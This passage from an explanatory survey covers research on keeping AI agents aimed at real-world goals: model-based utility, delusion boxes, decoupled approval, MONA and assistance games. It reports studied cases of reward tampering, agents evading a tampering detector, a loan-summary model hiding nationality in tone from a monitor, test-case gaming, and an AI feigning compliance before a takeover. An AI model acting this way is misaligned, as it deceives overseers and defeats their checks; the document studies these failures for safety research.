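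He got the idea from his own motives. When he can't see or hear his dogs, he believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and he still cares about their happiness. When he watches a film on television, he sees things that aren't real, but they change only his model of make-believe worlds.

Let h be the agent's history, q the model that best explains it, and z a possible sequence of hidden states in that model. Then the utility of the history is

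u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

The agent scores each hidden sequence that could lie behind its observations, weights each score by that sequence's probability, and adds up the results. The target is therefore a latent variable, which the agent never observes directly and has to infer. If an apricot on the plate scores 1 and its absence scores 0, the sum is the probability that there is an apricot on the plate, given everything the agent has seen and done. If the agent tapes a picture to its own camera, the taping is part of its history, so under a good model the picture is not evidence of an apricot. Hibbard therefore insists that the utility function depend on actions as well as observations.

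He works through two small examples. In the first, three on-off switches follow a fixed pattern, with a 1 per cent chance at each step that one of them comes out the wrong way. The agent can see two of the switches, or it can turn on a delusion box and choose what it sees. It scores 1 whenever it correctly names the position of the third switch, which it never sees. After learning the pattern in a training period, the agent leaves the box off, because with the box on it would have to extrapolate from memory, and the random errors would make its guesses less and less accurate.

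In the second example, a visible switch keeps its position for four steps and then moves to a random one, and the agent scores by predicting the next position. It can predict correctly with certainty on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average score is 0.875. With the delusion box on, the average falls to 0.5.

Hibbard explains that these agents maximise their utility by making their estimates more accurate, so they need to keep observing. That holds for agents that score by guessing correctly, but an AI that scores when there is an apricot on the plate would lose little if its sensors stopped working once the apricot was in place and unlikely to move. Hibbard similarly notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe. So his formula makes the delusion box unattractive but doesn't always give the agent a reason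 to keep its sensors working.

Hibbard offers the two cases as demonstrations and doesn't claim a proof for a broad class of agents. He does prove that an agent won't rewrite its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain and nothing in the environment can read or alter its program. Such an agent therefore won't give itself a goal that would make the delusion box attractive.

### Finding the apricot in the model

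The designers have to write the goal before the agent has learned its model, so in Hibbard's scheme they write a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and the agent looks for the part of its model that matches. The specification might include a name, an address, photographs or a mathematical description. In the first switch example, the specification was "the environment variable that is not observed", which worked because exactly one variable matched. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match appears. Hibbard concedes that the method can't work in an arbitrary environment, but he expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that match.

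Hibbard assumes that the matching algorithms exist without describing them. In the discussion under *Half-baked idea*, an informal post on learning environmental goals, the poster asks whether this part of Hibbard's paper ignores the main problem. The post suggests an alternative for an AI that watches a room full of animals through a camera. The AI would note how the animals in the video move and how large they are, then search for the world model that contains the most objects with those properties. A model of the camera's screen contains only the animals in view, while a model of the world contains many more, so the search should favour the model of the world. One reader objected that the AI might assign the properties to atoms or individual cells. He also distrusted demonstrations in grid worlds, because researchers can cheat their way around these difficulties there without noticing.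 Human values, according to *The Pointers Problem*, depend on latent variables in people's own models, so some of what people want may not be in the AI's model.

Taylor and colleagues suggest showing the system an example. Someone puts a sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the designers record which state the system's model says the world is in. Call this state G. The system then tries to bring about states like G. To measure likeness, the designers use a function φ that compresses a state of the model into a few numbers, and they set

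U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

so that utility rises as a state S gets closer to G. Whether this works depends on φ. In state A, the system has put a sandwich in the room. In state B, it has put a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button. The current readings are the same in both states, but moving the camera would show that the sandwich in state B is printed on paper. If the designers choose φ so that it helps to predict future observations, φ will probably separate A from B.

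This doesn't work for state C, in which the system has unplugged its sensors and connected itself to a delusion box that responds to every action just as state A would. No future observation can distinguish C from A, so a φ chosen for prediction may treat them as the same. Taylor and colleagues propose taking the past into account too. Just before entering the box, the system could still have looked up and seen that there was no sandwich, so that earlier state is far from A. If φ's value can change only slowly over time, φ must place C close to that earlier state and therefore far from A. Taylor and colleagues call this approach plausible but say it still needs theoretical and empirical work.

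### Rewards that read the agent's beliefs

Everitt and colleagues restate Hibbard's proposal in the terms they use for reward tampering. An agent that plans needs a predictive model, which forecasts future observations from past observations and actions. The model usually compresses that history into a belief state, B_t, which contains the information needed for forecasting. The belief state might be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world, or the internal state of a neural network. The reward function computes a belief-based reward, R(B_t; Θ), directly from the belief state, so observations affect the reward only through the agent's beliefs.

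On the grid where the agent could cover its view with fake diamonds, it starts with a clear view and can restore that view later by adding a fifth fake. The positions of the real diamonds therefore affect what the agent will see, so a model trained to predict future observations can predict better by tracking them. A reward function that reads those positions can then give reward only for real diamonds, which removes the incentive to place fakes.

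But the meaning of a belief state depends on the model that produced it. Suppose the world is in state 1 or state 2, and the agent is 90 per cent sure it is in state 1. One predictive model might write this belief as (0.9, 0.1), and another, which lists the states in reverse order, as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that gives more reward when the first number is higher would reward state 1 under the first model and state 2 under the second. If the agent's model changed from the first to the second, its goal would reverse even though the world and the reward function stayed the same. The agent could cause such a change by tampering with its model, but ordinary further training could also cause it.

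As with a changing reward function, an agent's incentives depend on whether it anticipates changes to its model when planning. An agent that anticipates a change may have reason to preserve the old model, which is a problem for designers who want it to keep learning. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that ignores such changes has no reason to influence future models, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The incentive to falsify observations also disappears, but only if the reward function can accurately determine from the belief state whether the agent has done the task.

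To preserve its goal, a planning agent could also make a matching change to the reward function whenever the model changes. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski suggests building this into the learning process. The paper starts with a system that learns to build bridges from labelled examples. If the system trains a classifier on its observations, it can satisfy the classifier by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. The designers can add such tricks to the training set as negative examples, but they can't foresee them all, especially while the rest of the system keeps learning and the classifier stays fixed.

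Demski calls his alternative model-utility learning. One part of the system learns a model of the world and is trained only to predict well. Another part learns a classifier that takes the model's state as input and decides whether it contains a properly built bridge. The designers keep the original examples, and when the model changes, the system works out what they look like in the new model and refits the classifier to give the right answers on them. In the two-state case, refitting would correct the reversed numbers, because the examples of state 1 would now appear as (0.1, 0.9) and the classifier would learn to accept them.

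The classifier might also reject a trick that nobody had thought of, because the plan does not involve building a bridge. Demski thinks this is reasonable to expect but doesn't claim it is guaranteed, since the labels fit "whatever people labelled as a bridge" just as well as they fit actual bridges.

### A test with a widening range of action

Yudkowsky's article sketches a toy problem for testing whether an agent has acquired an environmental goal. The environment has hidden variables E_1 to E_n, and E_1 is the goal, such as an apricot on the plate. The agent receives a complicated percept S, analogous to a camera image, and a simple reward R. At first, the designers restrict the agent's actions, for example by capping each number it can output at 0.5. Under this restriction, only the first few hidden variables can change, and R always equals E_1. When the designers loosen the restriction,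 the agent can also change the other variables, and some of these changes produce R while E_1 is 0, with less effort than a real success takes.

Yudkowsky expects an agent trained by ordinary methods to learn to produce apricots in the first phase, then switch to the easier ways of getting R in the later phases. The designers want an agent that uses its wider range of actions to pursue E_1 more effectively.

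In one version of the test, the range widens repeatedly, and during the early widenings the agent also receives a warning signal, Q, that means "that was a fake way of obtaining R". Partway through, the designers switch Q off. An apricot version might have these stages:

| Stage | What the AI can newly reach | New shortcut to the reward | Warning Q | What a pass would look like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
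| 1 | Apricots on the table | None | Not needed | It puts apricots on the plate |
| 2 | Wax fruit and a trolley | Serve a wax apricot | On | It leaves the wax and fetches apricots by trolley |
| 3 | The observer's button and a cupboard | Press the button | On | It leaves the button and uses the apricots in the cupboard |
| 4 | The reward wire and the orchard | Short the wire | Off | It leaves the wire and picks apricots |

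The last column matters because an agent that stopped learning after stage 1 would never touch the wire. The test therefore requires the agent to get better at producing E_1 as its range grows.

Two further conditions prevent other false passes. First, the agent must at some point be able to interfere with S, for example by putting a television screen in front of the camera. If some part of the camera image always matched the plate, the agent might have learned to pursue only that part. Its success would then depend on a link that a more capable agent could break. Second, the agent must at some point become able to interfere with Q. Otherwise, the designers would have given it a more reliable warning signal than any they could provide in reality.

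Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes a smaller demonstration. It requires an algorithm that has a causal model of its environment and can learn concepts at any level of that model, including sense data. The algorithm must be able to pursue a learned goal, and it passes if it pursues only the real thing even though it could deceive its own senses or make fake objects.

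Even passing stage 4 would be limited evidence about an agent that can plan far ahead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that may not pursue reward before a takeover, except to avoid suspicion, because it expects to gain so much by tampering afterward. Such an agent could leave the wire alone at every stage of the test and still want the reward.

### Avoiding tampering or identifying the cause

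Training with the warning signal aims to teach the agent not to tamper. The agent still learns from R, and the designers hope it generalises from the fakes Q flagged to the ones it meets later. Yudkowsky's other approach is to look for a training method that singles out E_1 among the causes of the agent's percepts while the agent is passive and can't interfere with them. The agent would then have to keep pursuing E_1 after its range of action grows. He suggests starting with Bayesian networks, a standard statistical tool for modelling hidden causes, although this assumes the environment has a suitable structure.

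Yudkowsky thinks that training against tampering is worth trying and is closer to something researchers could do with existing software, but he prefers identifying the cause, because an agent trained not to tamper might learn only to avoid a particular kind of interference that it causes itself. If somebody else entered the room and held down the reward button, this agent would get its reward with or without apricots, and it would not have tampered. An agent whose goal is the apricot would still need to get one onto the plate. In the best case, he adds, an agent trained not to tamper would solve the problem by learning to identify causes.

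This is a judgement about how each approach would generalise, and he offers no result to support it. Identifying the cause also requires the training phase to single out E_1, and examples may not be enough to do that. But the intruder case shows that the two approaches have different goals, since an agent could never tamper and still have no interest in apricots.

### Building the parts

These proposals require an agent to have a model of the world, a goal correctly defined in terms of that model, and a history that shows how the task is going. Recent work is relevant to all three, though most of it was not designed to study tampering.

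*General agents contain world models* (2025), also circulated as *General agents need world models*, proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. It also gives a procedure for extracting the model from the agent's choices. Roughly, the agent can meet a goal either by taking action a first and then seeing a certain event happen at most k times in n attempts, or by taking action b first and then seeing it happen more than k times. The agent's first move shows which result it considers more likely, and varying k narrows down the event's probability. This suggests that a capable agent would have a model that a goal could refer to. However, the proof assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, and the sandwich problem arises because the system doesn't observe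 the full state.

Even when an AI has a model of the world, its designers may be unable to attach a goal to that model. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal to direct an AI toward the human values represented in its own model, assumes an agent built to search explicitly for actions that maximise a given utility function. A system trained end to end as a single network has no separate place to put such a function.

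*State2State* (2026) trains language-model agents to reach particular states of their environment. An explorer, which can act at random, first collects reachable states. A fixed rule then rewards the agent for matching one of them. This goal is clearly environmental, but the training program can check the state directly, so the agent has no camera or observer to deceive.

*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) computes rewards from the hidden states of Dreamer, an agent that learns a compressed model of its surroundings. Agents rewarded for control over future states positioned themselves to keep several paths open. The study shows that designers can compute a reward from a model that is still developing, as Hibbard and Everitt's group envisage. But these rewards were for things like novelty, information and control, which don't require anybody to find a particular object, such as an apricot,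 in the model.

If the reward depends on an agent's beliefs about the world, designers have to read those beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues warn that if the reward function misreads some belief states, the agent may be able to earn reward by getting into those states. They expect belief states to be interpretable in principle, because an agent with no reason to alter its predictive model will keep a stable relationship between the world and its beliefs. To test this kind of interpretation in practice, researchers in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained small probes to read from a language model's internal activity what it took each square of a grid to contain. Probes with a hidden layer were right about 70 per cent of the time, and linear probes between about 20 and 40 per cent. This is good evidence that the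 model has a coarse map of the grid, but an agent optimising against such a probe would have many errors to exploit.

Putting the goal in the world model also makes that model a more valuable target for outside attackers. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) points out that an attacker who can manipulate a world model can affect planning, training and evaluation at the same time.

A belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises. If nothing the agent has seen or done reveals whether the apricot is on the plate, its beliefs won't either. Training a model to predict observations also gives it no incentive to track the apricot if no possible future observation depends on it. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) found that language-model agents often fail to learn the details of their environment. The main reason was too little exploration,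 since developers usually optimise these agents to finish a task in as few steps as possible. Everitt and colleagues suggest giving the reward only when it is clear that the agent has done the task, which would give the agent an incentive to check, though this works only if checking can reveal whether the task is done.

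## The person's approval of each action as the goal

An AI whose goal is to get an apricot onto a plate chooses how to do it, so a lot depends on how well its designers have defined success. They could instead have the AI do what a person would approve of at each step, without planning toward any outcome, including later approval.

### Christiano's rule

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. His essay *Approval directed agents*, hosted on Arbital, describes an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. In situation s, Arthur estimates the rating A(s, a) that Hugh would give each available action a if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[A(s, a)]. A reinforcement learning agent maximises a sum of rewards over many steps, whereas Arthur maximises only the expected rating of his current action.

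Hugh, the person, rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur, the AI, acts on a prediction of how Hugh would rate each action. The prediction can assume that Hugh has hours to think, many assistants and powerful computers.

To see why this removes the reward for capturing the evaluator, suppose the observer in the apricot scene rates each of ten steps between 0 and 1. Honest work scores 0.8 a step, or 8 in total. If the AI spends the first step persuading her to accept anything as an apricot, it scores 0.1 for that step and 1 for each of the other nine, or 9.1 in total. An agent that maximises the total will persuade her. An approval-directed agent compares only the ratings for the current step, 0.1 and 0.8, and does the honest work. Even if she mistook the manipulation for harmless chat and rated it 0.8, the AI would gain nothing by choosing it over honest work.

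Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh felt apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would put little effort into its work. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal would pursue that goal and have a motive to hide the error.

Hugh has to choose his rating scale carefully. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead rates driving onto a bridge that collapses −100 and needless caution 0.9, the expected rating for driving falls to 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so Arthur stays where he is.

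### Asking about one action while taking another

The rule has a gap when Arthur has to learn Hugh's ratings from examples. If Hugh enters a rating after Arthur acts, the action may already have changed Hugh or the device that records the rating. Arthur needs only one step to press the observer's button himself. Christiano would not use this version in a high-stakes situation.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind later tried to close the gap in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). They start from a safe but impractical procedure in which the agent describes each action to a supervisor, who rates it before the agent carries it out, so the action can't corrupt its own rating. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without making the agent wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and asks the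 supervisor to rate the other. Training updates the policy using only that rating.

Suppose the agent can fetch an apricot, which the supervisor rates 1, or knock the rating device, which she rates 0 but which adds 10 to any reading at that step. It currently does each half the time. If it gets a rating for the action it has just taken, fetching scores 1 and knocking scores 10, so it learns to knock. With decoupled approval, a question about fetching returns 1 or 11, depending on which action the agent took, and averages 6. A question about knocking returns 0 or 10 and averages 5. Fetching still scores 1 higher than knocking, as it does in the supervisor's own ratings.

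In general, the reading is δ(s, k) + c, where δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true approval of the queried action k in state s, and c is the corruption caused by the action taken. Policy-gradient training, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, multiplies the reading by ∇log π(k | s), the direction that makes k more likely. The agent draws k independently of the action taken, so the corruption contributes E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)] on average. The second factor is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. The expected update is therefore the same as without tampering.

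This proof assumes that tampering shifts the ratings of all actions equally. An action that raised only its own rating would violate this assumption, for example if the AI persuaded the supervisor that it is good to be persuaded by AIs. Uesato and his colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real settings. Some restriction is necessary, though, because an agent can't learn anything if its device always shows the same number.

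They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks encodes the feedback as a number, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. The agent had to collect small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor that unlocked a door to a large apple worth 10. The approval ratings came from a neural network that had learned the task with secure rewards, and they were not designed to penalise tampering.

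| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
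| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6 per cent is roughly the rate of accidental tampering. Most of the improvement came from optimising approval one step at a time. Without decoupling, such an agent threw a block if it met one on its way to the apples, but it didn't go looking for blocks. The agent trained with the detector learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

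These are averages over two training runs, and the approval came from a network that already knew how to do the task. A human supervisor would have to imagine the results of actions that the agent never took. *REALab* (2020), the paper on the platform, also notes that the blocks are less involved in the task than people are in real life, which makes tampering less likely there.

### MONA

The most developed version of the idea is MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, want to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In such a hack, an agent earns a high reward by a strategy its designers wouldn't want, and at least two of its steps are needed together to get that reward. In state s_i, an ordinary agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

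r(s_i, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards

A MONA agent learns to choose the action that maximises

r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still do useful groundwork, but only if the overseer can see its purpose. In a causal influence diagram, a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present state and rewards, but not later ones. It therefore still has a reason to make the overseer think well of its current action.

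The team compared the two kinds of training in three environments, with the same rewards for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but very simple tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA agent scored lower on the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

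In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The team had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary agent scored higher than should be possible without using nationality, and the monitor hardly ever caught it. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. When a Welsh and an English applicant had identical finances, it described the English applicant's in more doubtful terms. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality made no difference to its results.

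The third environment is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in, so an agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. Agents that optimised over enough steps learned to do this, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's foresight, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking.

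The team also tried basing approval on results. They let a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used its score as the approval for the summary. The hack returned, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone passed hidden information to the frozen copy. So the overseer has to judge whether an action seems good without seeing how it turned out. Silver and Sutton instead want grounded rewards, which depend on an action's results. Their agents could discover good strategies that no expert would have approved, but they could also learn hacks that experts miss.

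The environments were designed to make hacking easy to produce and see, and the two with language models had only two steps. So they show that the mechanism works but provide little evidence about how often it would matter in practice.

### Judging invented cases

People can also approve or disapprove of an AI's understanding of a goal. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski proposes this as a fix for his bridge-building system, whose classifier may learn to identify whatever people labelled as a bridge instead of actual bridges. More examples of the usual kind won't correct this error.

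In what Demski calls human hypothesis evaluation, the system gets people's feedback on its hypotheses about the goal and tries to predict that feedback when choosing between them. He isn't sure exactly how this should work, but one version has people classify made-up cases, including bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody is judging bridges. For the apricot, a case might be an apricot on a plate aboard an abandoned ship, with no observer and no button. People would say there is an apricot on the plate. A classifier that had learned "the observer presses the button" would output "no," so the system would favor one that had learned about apricots.

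The people answering are still evaluators, though, so the hypothesis that the goal is "whatever people say when somebody describes the case to them" would also fit every invented case. The method rules out the hypothesis that ties the goal to labels inside the scene, but not this one. The method also requires the system to describe the contents of its model in terms people can understand, which Demski calls "its own pandora's box". In a comment, he suspects that a utility function may be the wrong thing to learn. It might be better to learn what a person would want the AI to do in a given situation, which is close to Christiano's rule.

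### Approval from a learned model

A person can't rate every plan that an AI considers. People consider several plans a second, or millions a year, according to *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a post from March 2026. An AI doing many years of work would need billions or trillions of ratings, and its plans would be written in terms of a world model that people can't read. The ratings would have to come from a learned substitute for the person, which might be wrong. IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, was Christiano's programme for building approval-directed agents. The post expresses doubt that IDA would work very well, but defends the idea of approval-directed agents separately from it.

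He compares approval with the earlier remedy for agents that rewrite their own reward function, which is to have them judge plans by their present function. Similarly, an agent that maximises a person's evaluation will manipulate her, so it should judge plans by how she would evaluate them now. She will generally give a low score to a plan to brainwash her. In this version, the AI may think many steps ahead, as long as her present judgement ranks the plans.

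The author offers human pride as evidence that a mind can work this way. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking him honest, and Hugh would then be impressed, but Alex drops the plan because he imagines Hugh being appalled by it now. The author admits that Alex might go ahead anyway if other considerations outweighed this one. Asked whether the analogy leads to a safe design, he answers "I don't know!"

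A commenter objected that if the imagined approval drifts away from what is good, no feedback will correct it. The author replied that he studies what some people sometimes do in order to learn how such motives work, and doesn't mean to copy them into AIs. That is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection. The pride example shows that an inner judge can restrain a capable mind, but it offers much less evidence about how designers could keep the judge accurate.

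Christiano also warns that an agent that maximises predicted approval may find actions that its overseer, Hugh, would rate highly only because he misunderstands them. He proposes making the agent's internal steps approval-directed too. Hugh wouldn't approve of the agent searching for his mistakes, so it wouldn't do so. Christiano thinks the most important open question is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent this way without goal-directed behaviour appearing inside it.

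The only direct test of learned approval in MONA is a small one, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026). It replaced the exact approval with simple classifiers that predicted whether an action belonged to intended behaviour or to hacking. In the original team's released data, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5 per cent of cases, and the MONA agent with exact approval behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. Heath's best agent with learned approval never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original, and mostly ran each configuration once. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The result is consistent with learned approval being safe, but also with its being too weak to teach the agent anything.

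### Foresight from the overseer

Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so his decisions are limited by the weaker of the two. Farquhar and his colleagues illustrate this limit with Move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. A MONA agent would be very unlikely to have learned it, since no overseer would have approved it in advance.

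Christiano gives several reasons why the limit might be higher than it looks. The imagined Hugh can think for longer than would be practical if he made the decision himself. He can also rate very small decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should explore next, and billions of those could add up to a system much smarter than he is. One approval-directed agent could help oversee its successor. The MONA team adds that judging a plan is easier than devising one, and that the agent can explain its reasons before the overseer decides.

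The March 2026 post doubts that the person's approval of each action is a good goal. An AI inventing futuristic nanotechnology might consider exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances" (a made-up phrase), which a present-day supervisor would not understand. One reader suggested rewarding the AI for explanations the simulated person can follow, and rejecting the plan if there are none. That keeps the person in charge but rules out any good plan that nobody can explain to her.

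In 2025 the MONA team advised against using the method on the systems of that time, because people could still detect and patch those systems' reward hacks. The team expects the method to be worth using despite this drawback once AIs can hide their hacks, since training an AI against a monitor may only teach it to evade the monitor.

### One misleading step

MONA does not address single actions that earn undeserved approval, such as a chatbot's flattering answer. In the programming environment, for example, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test case and returned the expected result. In *MONA*, a blog post on the same work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that single steps are still easier to control, because one action gives an agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation and designers can make each step small enough to limit its effects.

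Under the post, a reader asked whether training would simply teach an agent to fool its judges. A reply gave the example of an AI booking a table at a restaurant. The overseer might carelessly approve a click on the menu, but at the next step she would see where it had led and approve going back. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. This works only if the harm from an action shows up at the next step and can be undone, and the MONA team says nobody knows how short the steps of a strongly superhuman AI would have to be.

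Approved steps also don't always lead to an approved result. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that the path to a disastrous hack might be the one that seems best to people at every step. The agent might also have learned a goal different from its reward, and use a single action to commit its later selves to that goal. MONA's training gives it no incentive to do this, but an agent could learn to do it in some other way.

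## The person's own aims as a hidden quantity to infer

An approval-directed AI inherits its overseer's mistakes, because an action she wrongly approves of counts as good. An AI could instead aim at what she wants, and treat her ratings, button presses and other behavior as evidence about it. In the apricot scene, the payoff would then depend on the plate and on her wish, which is a latent variable, and not on the button. An AI with this target would gain nothing by forging a press, and would lose evidence about her wish.

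### Two players and one payoff

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program tries to work out what somebody wants from how she behaves, typically by watching an expert and looking for a reward function that her behaviour maximises. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in using this method to align an AI. A robot that adopted the inferred reward function as its own would notice that people want coffee in the morning and start wanting coffee itself. The method also assumes that the expert acts as if the robot weren't there, and somebody who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where she keeps the spare supplies.

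Their alternative is a game between a human and a robot, also called an assistance game. In each state s, the human takes an action a_H and the robot an action a_R, and each sees what the other does. Both receive the same payoff, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where θ stands for what the human wants. θ never changes, and the human knows it from the start, while the robot has only a prior, a starting set of probabilities over the possible values of θ. Both players try to maximise the sum of the payoffs, with later ones counting for less. So the robot's goal of getting the human what she wants is fixed from the beginning, and only its beliefs about θ change.

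Because the human and the robot share the payoff, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. In one example, the two make office supplies. The human can make two items, and the robot can then make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of either. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she acted alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects this would conclude only that θ is below 0.5, take the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each to signal that she values them about equally, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

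Computing the best pair of strategies, though, assumes that both players can follow a plan worked out in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality.

### What the AI would want from feedback

Everitt and colleagues analyse a closely related design, which they call direct learning. The agent tries to maximise the intended reward, R(S_t; Θ_*), and uses user-supplied data, such as corrections or demonstrations, only to learn about Θ_*. Its actions cannot affect Θ_*, but it could still interfere with the data, so Everitt and colleagues ask when it would have reason to.

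They adapt their three assumptions about reward functions to this design. The data must affect the world only through what the agent does with them, knowing what the user wants must not help predict how the world will change, and the reward must not depend on the data themselves, as it would if each button press were worth a point. The data can then affect the reward only through the agent's later actions, so the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative about what the user wants.

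On the grid of rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that trusts the user visits her as soon as possible. The agent that ignores future changes to its goal meets her only because she is on its path. If the grid also had an unreliable source of corrections, the direct learner would not update on them.

The assumptions are most doubtful when the person works alongside the AI. Her actions are then evidence of what she wants, but they also change the world, so the AI can have a reason to influence them both for their effects and for the information they provide.

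### One press, worked by hand

Suppose the observer wants either an apricot or a plum, and the AI thinks each equally likely. It puts an apricot on the plate. If she wants an apricot, she presses the button with probability 0.9, and if she wants a plum, she presses it by mistake with probability 0.1. She presses. By Bayes' rule, the AI's new belief that she wants an apricot is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

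If the AI pushes the button down itself, the button goes down whatever she wants, so the press should not change the AI's belief. The last row of the table shows the result when the AI's model leaves out the AI's own presses and treats every press as hers.

| Who pressed | Chance of a press if she wants an apricot | Chance if she wants a plum | Belief in "apricot" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
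| The AI, with a correct model | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The AI, with a model that treats every press as hers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the AI must then serve one fruit and scores 1 for the right one, its expected score is 0.5 without feedback. Waiting for her verdict raises this to 0.9, because her not pressing the button is as informative as her pressing it. If the AI presses the button itself, and its model is correct, its expected score stays at 0.5. This illustrates Everitt and colleagues' result that feedback is valuable only for what it reveals.

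With the faulty model, an AI that caused a press by accident would become 90 per cent sure of something it had no evidence for, even with no motive to deceive itself.

### The designer's model of the person

The example assumed chances of 0.9 and 0.1. In a real system, they would come from the likelihood function, which gives the probability of each piece of behaviour for each thing the person might want. An AI can usually improve such a function by comparing its predictions with what happens. But Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody observes Θ_* or the rewards that follow from it, so no data inside the model can correct the likelihood function, and the designer has to specify it.

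A common assumption, called noisy rationality, is that people usually take the action that serves them best and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. A number λ represents how reliably the AI assumes the person does this. If λ is 0, the AI treats her behaviour as random and learns nothing from it. If λ is very large, the AI expects her to act perfectly, and because many different wishes would lead to the same perfect behaviour, it can't easily tell which one she has. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did best with a value in between.

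Noisy rationality assumes that feedback comes from someone trying to get what she wants. That assumption fails if a robot arm is holding down the button or the AI has misled the observer, so the AI may read tampered data as sincere. An AI with a wrong likelihood may also make the opposite error and dismiss a sincere correction as noise. Everitt and colleagues note that designers could avoid writing the likelihood by asking what the feedback would have been if the AI had behaved harmlessly.

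### Wants and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem remains even without tampering. They give the AI a large advantage by assuming that it already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and only has to work out why.

They describe a person by a pair. The reward function R is what she wants, and the planner p is the way she turns wants into behaviour, including all her biases. A pair explains her behaviour π if p(R) = π. For any reward function at all, some planner makes the pair fit, since a planner could produce π whatever R happened to be. Suppose the observer always presses for apricots and never for plums. All of these explanations predict that equally well:

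| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Apricots | Fairly sensibly, with ordinary human biases |
| Anything but apricots | By the same method applied to the reverse of her wishes |
| Nothing | She behaves this way regardless of what she wants |
| To do exactly what she does | She takes the action that is most rewarding at that moment |

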